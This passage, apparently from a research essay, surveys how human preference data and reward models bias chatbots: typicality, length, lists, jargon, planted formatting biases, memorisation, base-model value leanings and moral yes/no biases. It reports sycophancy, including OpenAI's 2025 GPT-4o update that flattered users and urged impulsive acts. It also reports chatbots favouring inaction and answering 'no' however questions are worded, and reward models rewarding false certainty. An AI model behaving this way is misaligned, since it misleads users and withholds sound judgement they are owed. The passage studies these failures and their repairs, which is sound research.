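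Real answers can differ in typicality by much more than these two jokes. In the matched pairs, each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the odds that the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score by 1.42. Ideal training raises this factor to the power 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, this mild preference among raters would multiply the model's odds of giving the more typical answer by about 33. On this estimate, the trained model considerably amplifies the raters' bias, even though the reward model only copies it.

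The estimate of α may be too high, because some of the apparent effect of typicality could be an effect of quality. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may also assign clear writing a higher probability. A broader check on four preference datasets found that five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence still, because the check didn't control even for correctness, and GPT-4 had supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

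### Does typicality bias explain why chatbots repeat themselves?

Typicality bias would be enough to narrow a model's answers, but it is probably not the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to instructions. It also cites a study in which some model families lost most of their variety while learning to imitate demonstrations, before any preference training.

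Their own experiments suggest that the loss of variety is reversible. They gave four small chatbots questions from three large surveys and measured how often two answers to the same question matched. Three of the chatbots typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After the researchers fine-tuned them on enough real survey answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming tasks, some of the models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought those closer to the human level too.

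This doesn't refute the argument about raters, because Skobelev and colleagues trained models to imitate varied human answers, while RLHF fits models to human comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from raters who prefer typical text would only measure that preference more precisely.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The researchers reason that the most typical reply to this request is a varied list. Averaged over the models they tested, the diversity of jokes rose from 30.0 to 62.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. But a plain request for five jokes already reached 58.8, so adding probabilities accounted for little of the gain. Their share of the gain was larger for poems, where diversity was 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for lists and 21.9 for lists with probabilities.

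*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage within 100 answers when simply asked for all of them, but 78% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. Other repairs change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

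### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

People who compare chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one set of votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the winners and 32% of the losers. This preference could be a bias, but longer answers may also contain more information, and lists are often easier to read.

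In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one such feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. The table gives their examples for a question about the benefits of exercise and the results of a fix they tried later.

| Feature | Change made to the answer | Effect of the repair on disagreement with people |
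|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded a short sentence with needless detail | −3.4 points |
| Structure | Turned a sentence into a numbered list | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | Replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" | −17.1 points |
| Sycophancy | Praised the user's "insightful question" | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | Replaced a specific explanation with four general claims | −22.8 points |

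Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Across the five features, people's choices correlated negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while the models' choices correlated positively and about three times as strongly (+0.36).

The average combines different kinds of bias. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked the lists about as much, so the models were mostly copying human taste. By contrast, people were less keen on jargon in the rewritten pairs, where it was the main difference, than the training data might suggest. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. Perhaps the technical answers won because experts had written them or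 because they were more precise, but the reward models seem to have learned to favor the jargon itself.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the training data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then fine-tuned the models on these pairs to teach them that the feature doesn't make an answer better. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard benchmark. But disagreement rose for structure and sycophancy, as the table shows. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the repair made them favour both too little.

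Developers may have overcorrected for length in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the leader of a widely used benchmark. They paired a wrong answer to a school maths problem with either a correct answer of about 170 words or a correct one padded to about 480. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove this bias, chose it less often when it was long, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

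The audit also found that all five models penalised hedging. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it should be unsure. Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not raters, so their results don't show whether the models learned this bias from people.

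Their repair works inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before calculating the score. They averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction representing hedging. Then they removed that direction from each answer's numbers before scoring it. This reduced the hedging and length biases, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%.

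### Biases invented from accidents of the data

A reward model can learn a preference from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a dataset of about 70,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, it chose the list 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model chose the list 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs, it chose the list 77.5% of the time.

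The planted pairs all had the same bias, unlike the randomly switched labels in Wu's experiment. No other comparison in the data contained a list, so none contradicted them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted this bias on purpose, but a few hundred lopsided comparisons could easily get into a real dataset by chance.

Further training amplified the planted biases, because a language model can add bold text or a list more easily than it can improve the content of its answers. The effect was strongest when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of this on 20,000 requests produced about as much bias as training once on answers to 60,000 requests. Even the reward model trained without the planted pairs made a chatbot use more lists and bold text.

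Removing all answers with lists or bold text from the training data discarded 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. A better method trained the reward model to produce two scores, one that captures the effect of formatting and one that should reflect only quality. Using the quality score alone, the reward model chose bold text 50.5% of the time instead of 89%, and lists 53% instead of 92.5%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. But this kind of correction covers only the features someone has identified. Another reward model, which its developers had corrected for several other biases, favoured lists more than the model they started from (84% against 68.5%).

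In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for patterns nobody had planted in PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies described earlier, and in a similar dataset called Community. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with every comparison included in 20 subsets and missing from five. If the model gives the rater's verdict a probability of 90% after training on a comparison and 60% otherwise, the 30-point difference measures how far it memorised that comparison instead of predicting it from a general rule.

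In PRISM, which contains answers from 21 chatbots, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward model had learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots and score it highly, so it had to memorise the cases in which a less popular chatbot had won. In Community, it memorised many comparisons by less educated participants. The dataset's creators had recruited nearly all of them in a second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward model was learning this group's requests and preferences. Both patterns are weak evidence of what makes an answer good, and a reward model that relies on them may do badly on new chatbots or new users.

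The same experiments show how a reasonable tendency among raters becomes a bias in the reward model. Raters usually prefer answers that are longer and that comply with the request. The reward model learned this as a general rule and memorised exceptions, such as when a rater preferred a one-word reply or a refusal. It had no memorised exceptions for new comparisons, so it applied the rule even where raters would not have.

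Verhoeven and colleagues describe these findings as associations, not proof of what happens inside a reward model. They used a network with only a billion parameters, but a smaller set of tests on a larger network led to the same conclusions.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the research back to measurements by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022. These and later studies found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size and often became worse after preference training. In 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a likely reason in the preference data. When answers were equal in truthfulness and other qualities, raters were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs.

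The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

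The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's own account, and because several things changed at once, we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. The small group of users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Measuring whether users like a model does not show whether they like it for the wrong reasons.

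Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. Take a request in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before reinforcement learning. In the ideal case, training changes this probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

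If raters choose agreeing answers over correcting ones 52.5% of the time and β = 1, agreeing answers score 0.1 higher. With λ = 0.1, a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterwards, and one that agreed 1% of the time will agree just under 3% of the time. A model that starts out confident of the facts is therefore much less affected by its raters' bias. The exponential also gives great weight to extreme scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average.

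Strong preferences count for more in the Bradley-Terry model, so counting how often raters prefer agreement doesn't show whether the reward model will favour it. For example, in nine of ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, 60% of raters might prefer the agreeing answer. In the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous, only 1% might. The average log-odds of preferring agreement would then be slightly negative, so the reward model would on average favour correction, although most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

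Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested something false, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored better and less sycophantic on the others.

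Fein and colleagues looked only at questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured agreeing with it between 24% and 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model was the worst. Reward models have improved since then, but one of the newer ones still reached 58%.

The repair that worked for length and hedging failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems. This makes sense, because agreement is often a sign of a good answer, as when a chatbot confirms a user's correct sum.

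Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They haven't tested this exact version, although Papadatos and Freedman found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a program that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when a user only hints at the belief. A model in training might also learn to agree in ways the program misses.

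Changing who does the rating may be simpler. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Users who give thumbs-up ratings are judging answers to their own requests. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people judged answers to requests they had not written, and they chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, since the flattery was so exaggerated that it may have put people off.

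## Which distortions come from the model itself?

Two developers can train reward models on the same comparisons and get models that favour different values. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on text, and the raters' judgements only adjust it. Some of its preferences may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from any rater.

### "Love" and "freedom"

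In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had made two of these models using the same preference data, but had built one on Llama and the other on Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama model to "freedom".

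Because a single pair of models could differ by chance, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers came from a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friends").

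When asked for the best thing, the six models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the four built on Gemma did.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This suggests that the scores reflect something like a value, because a bias toward certain words would have raised those words' scores on both questions. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

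It also showed up among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards them. On average, the Gemma models' top ten words included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. With a second dictionary, Llama models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Of these five, only care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

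### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten reward models also differed in size, developer and training data, so this comparison can't show that the base model was responsible. Christian and colleagues next examined a small Llama model and a small Gemma model instead of reward models built on them. They compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same words as answers. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion, both in the chatbot versions and in the base models, so the difference existed before any preference training.

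They also compared the chatbots using the mathematics of reinforcement learning. As the previous section showed, ideal training on a score r multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), up to a constant. One can run this backwards. For any two models, the score that would turn the first into the second is

r(y) = λ log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + constant

Here π₁(y) and π₂(y) are the probabilities the two models give to answer y. If Gemma is the first model and Llama the second, r shows what a reward model would have to favour to turn Gemma into Llama. The raw formula gives extreme scores to nonsense that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each score by the average of the two probabilities.

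"Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chatbots, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models may not solve the problem.

### How much preference data does it take?

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, starting from the small Llama and Gemma chatbots and using identical data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed.

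They trained further pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

In two other cases, the gap remained even with a lot of data. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's at the largest amount of data. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

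These experiments mostly concern one-word answers to very abstract questions, so they don't show how much a chatbot's everyday advice would change. Neither answer is wrong, since many people would put love first and many others would choose freedom. The problem is that the choice of base model helped decide between them, when the developer may have made that choice only for performance.

### Framing, common words and missing context

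The 2025 study found other patterns that resemble human biases. On questions about the best thing, most of the reward models distinguished more sharply between pleasant words than between unpleasant ones. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed this clearly. Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment on holidays. People tend to pick the trip with more good features when asked which of two they would prefer, and the trip with more bad features when asked which they would cancel, even when it is the same trip.

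The comparison with people is only suggestive, because a sensible judge would also pay more attention to unpleasant words when looking for the worst thing. The finding matters more for data collection. Developers normally ask raters which answer is better, and this may leave a reward model less sensitive to differences between bad answers.

The reward models also tended to overvalue common words. After the researchers controlled for how pleasant each word was, more common words still scored higher in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This effect could come from the base models, which learn to give common words a high probability, or from raters' typicality bias. The study doesn't separate the two.

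Another distortion seems more likely to come from the preference data than from the model itself. The researchers compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors choose between pairs drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. Voters ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that mentions of minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that raters reject as unsafe, so the models learn to penalise the mention itself. If so, more data of the same kind would not correct the distortion.

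Overall, the models ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way as the voters, but about 78% the same way as one another. The voters were a self-selected group who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement was inevitable.

### Do chatbots exaggerate human biases?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested four chatbots on realistic moral dilemmas. In the first of their four studies, they compared the chatbots' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting, than the people did. People show this bias when, for example, they think it worse to cause a harm than to let it happen.

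404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A chatbot might say no when you ask whether to leave the call and help, and no again when you ask whether to stay on the call. On dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. For the four chatbots, the shift ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

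Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version showed both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained to predict people's choices in experiments, showed neither. Maier, one of the researchers, concluded that the effort to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases.

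This problem would be hard to notice in ordinary preference data. A rater who compares two answers to the first question about the roommate may reasonably prefer a cautious "no", and another rater may do the same for the second question. Each rater sees only one of the questions, so neither notices that the two "no" answers contradict each other.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used two base models, OLMo and T5, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions and example answers. They fine-tuned each base model on each set separately, running every combination three times with different random settings. Biases that came from the fine-tuning data should be similar in models that shared that data, while biases that came from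 pretraining, the original training on text, should be similar in models that shared a base.

They measured 32 biases by asking each question with and without something that should not affect the answer. Scores range from 1, the strongest possible shift in the expected direction, to −1, the strongest shift the other way. The table shows three scores before the swap. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is.

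| Bias | OLMo: base → fine-tuned | T5: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores on the first two biases and most T5 models still had positive ones, whichever data they had been fine-tuned on. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base also resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, sorting by base model scored 0.104, sorting by data 0.028 and sorting at random 0.014. Even 0.104 is a loose grouping. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

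The two studies can be reconciled. The base models in the table show almost no bias, as in Cheung and colleagues' experiment, and large biases appear only after fine-tuning. But the direction of those biases depends mostly on the base model. Fine-tuning may bring out a tendency the base model already had, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias.

A base model might also score near zero because it answers erratically, which would hide a bias it already has. This explanation works less well for Llama 3.1, because Centaur could answer such questions and still showed neither bias. The swap trained the models only to imitate example answers, so it doesn't measure how much training on raters' preferences can add. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, so pretraining data may not account for all the difference between them.

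Whether a distortion comes from the model itself probably depends on the kind of bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social stereotypes in more than 780 versions of models saved during training. They measured, for example, whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence calling Italians lazy than to one calling them diligent. In one small model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. The model favoured stereotypes more strongly when their words appeared together more often in its training text, and this changed little with later training.

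Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining, but their results suggest this won't be simple. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender bias closer to neutral on two tests, but race bias moved in opposite directions on the same tests.

By contrast, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base models with their later versions on questions such as whose military action was justified, and found that models acquire their geopolitical leanings after pretraining. Stereotypes are part of ordinary word patterns, but a chatbot's readiness to take sides may depend more on how developers train it to answer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that training after pretraining made models' estimates of human perspectives more consistent but, on average, less accurate, so a chatbot's consistency is weak evidence that it is right.

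### Biases in newer models

Chatbots newer than those Cheung and colleagues tested still give inconsistent answers to moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The answer format affected every model's answers, though not always by making it lean towards "no".

Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means consistent answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without step-by-step reasoning. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and the order of the options for the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, at −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it tended strongly (0.42) to affirm whatever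 the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A standard test that only reverses the question would have missed this tendency.

Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. The effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, much as people's answers in the kidney studies were least stable when the decision was close. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the answers. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions closely matched the models' ratings on a graded scale. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from how a model turns a judgement into "yes" or "no".

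Other recent tests suggest that models don't simply copy human biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on six biases and found that only anchoring ran in the human direction. Four of the others, including framing, leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five scenarios per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Perhaps models have learned to resist well-known biases and overcorrect. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Telling a model to restate the numbers in the question lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but five is too few to be sure of the effect.

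Anchoring also persists in models that can search for information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found it in all ten models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was almost nine times as large in the most affected model as in the least, so a developer who switches to a different model judge may also change the biases in the judgements.

### The base model fills the gaps

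Any set of comparisons leaves most possible questions unanswered. If no comparison bears on whether love ranks above freedom, a reward model can rank them either way and fit the data equally well. Training starts from the base model and adjusts it to fit the comparisons, so the base model's leaning largely survives on questions they don't cover.

Suppose one model starts as if it had already seen 20 comparisons between love and freedom, with freedom winning 15, and another starts as if freedom had won only five. Both then see the same new comparisons, in which raters split evenly.

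| New comparisons | First model's estimate that freedom wins | Second model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Neural networks don't literally count in this way, but the example shows why a large dataset can leave a gap, since very few of its 100,000 comparisons may bear on a particular value. It also shows why a developer can't avoid the problem by finding a neutral base model. Starting at 50% is still an assumption, and it would be wrong if most people preferred love.

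The landowners' case has the same structure. The judgements made before aeroplanes existed fit two different rules, so a model's judgement about the first flight would depend on which rule its earlier training favoured. Similarly, Llama and Gemma may have learned different normative assumptions from text, so they might interpret the smoker's behaviour differently.

These starting assumptions also make learning from human judgements practical. A network with no earlier training would have to learn English, chemistry and good manners from the raters' verdicts alone. Itzhak and colleagues cite LIMA, a study in which fine-tuning on just 1,000 good examples brought out strong abilities in a base model. The reward models in the word tests benefited in the same way. They were trained mostly on full answers to ordinary requests, yet they generally ranked pleasant words above unpleasant ones when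 asked for the greatest thing ever, because their base models had already learned what the words meant.

So developers would not want to remove the base model's influence, even if they could. But they could look for cases where its influence is too strong by training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons. Where those reward models disagree, the comparisons probably don't determine the answer, and raters could judge more cases of that kind. Agreement would be less informative, because base models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

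## Can biased judgements be corrected before a model learns from them?

The repairs for length, jargon and formatting each target a feature that someone had already noticed in a reward model. Developers could also act earlier by helping raters judge better, giving less weight to judgements that look biased, or training a reward model that represents disagreement among raters instead of giving a single score. Each approach relies on someone's view of what a better judgement would be.

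### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues keep the learning formula and try to change people's answers to fit it. Participants compared short routes driven by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The usual formula assumes people prefer the route that collects more points. An alternative assumes they prefer the route with less regret, meaning its moves are closer to the best available.

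These assumptions can conflict. Suppose one route goes three steps away from the goal and picks up two coins, while another goes three steps towards the goal and picks up none. The coin route scores −1 and the direct route −3. But the coin route leaves the vehicle six steps further from the goal, so it is four points worse overall. If a learner assumes people made one comparison when they made the other, it will misread a sensible answer.

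Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of steering people towards one rule or the other.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

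Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because it requires already knowing the scores the learner is meant to find. Teaching is more realistic, but calculating regret is hard. People who learned it and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. After people learned to judge by points, their answers fitted the points formula better, but the learner did worse with those answers than with untrained people's.

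Rewording the question is the easiest option. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random tunnels, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, which they had not intended. Developers would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

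These were small experiments on a toy task, and the researchers told participants how many points everything was worth. Raters of chatbot answers have no such list. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the two rules mostly disappears when people judge a single answer, so they expect their methods to matter more for long tasks. But their example of a winning lottery ticket applies more widely, because buying the ticket may have been a bad decision even though it won. If some raters judge outcomes and others judge decisions, a reward model will treat their differences as noise.

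Survey researchers have long dealt with problems like this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and falls short of the field's standards. Those standards include defining the population a survey represents and checking that its questions measure what they should. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because RLHF determines what a model may say. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one verdict. Clearer instructions can reduce confusion, but they also make the raters' verdicts depend more on the developer's values.

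Another option is to find or train better judges. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, take inspiration from "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train similar "superjudges" for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They suspect that debate would help sufficiently good judges overcome their biases but would make weaker judges' biases worse.

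Using teams of judges has a similar risk. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. On the Linda problem, where most people choose the wrong answer, a majority vote would be right less often than a single judge.

Researchers need questions with known answers to identify good judges. In an informal trial on computer science, Irving and Askell found that a layperson believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. They fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions. It is unclear whether skill at judging questions with known answers carries over to questions about values. Someone who answers the Linda problem correctly may be no better than anyone else at judging how to comfort a grieving friend.

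### Giving biased judgements less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the raters' choices as they are and change how much each one counts. For every comparison, a model judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice. It then estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter for that comparison is

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of almost 1, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05.

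Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer to the Linda problem and one chooses the correct answer. If β = 1 for all four, the best fit scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the model judge instead assigns D = 0.5 to each wrong choice and D = 0.2 to the correct one, the three wrong choices together have only a seventh as much influence as the correct choice when the two scores are equal. The best fit then scores the correct answer higher by about 2.5.

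Lowering β equally for all four raters would not help, because the formula would infer a larger gap from the same choices, still in favour of the wrong answer. A low β can't turn a wrong choice into evidence for the correct one, so the method works only if some raters avoided the bias.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They simulated the raters' choices, usually picking the biased answer three times as often as the sound one. Then they trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the language model gave the sound answer on 2,900 new questions from the larger set. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

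| Biased labels per sound label | Ordinary training (β = 1) | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three-quarters of the labels were biased and the rest were sound, ordinary training nearly eliminated sound answers. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher, so it doesn't preserve the raters' proportions. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than setting it to 1.

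The model judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. On the smaller set, a version that considered only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as ordinary training. A version that considered only the choice reached 54.6%. This makes sense because a rater who avoids a common bias provides especially useful evidence, and a judge that discounts every answer to a question likely to trigger that bias loses that evidence.

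These results show that the method can work when the biases are known, but they don't show how well it would work on real preference data. No real raters took part. Horter and colleagues also knew which answers to count as right, and used them to choose θ and k. In the larger set, "right" meant the option that was least biased by the dataset's own measure. The model judge for that set needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it consistently misidentified which answer was biased.

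The improvement depended heavily on how well the model judge could detect the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point. The method therefore offers little protection against a bias that the model judge shares or has not learned to recognise.

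False alarms could also be a bigger problem in ordinary data, where textbook biases are probably rarer. Suppose 5% of choices are biased, and a model judge flags 80% of those but also 20% of the sound ones. About five in six flagged choices would then be sound. Giving these sound choices less weight might do little harm if they were a random sample, but it would skew the data if the judge kept flagging the same kind of person or opinion.

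### Learning more than one score

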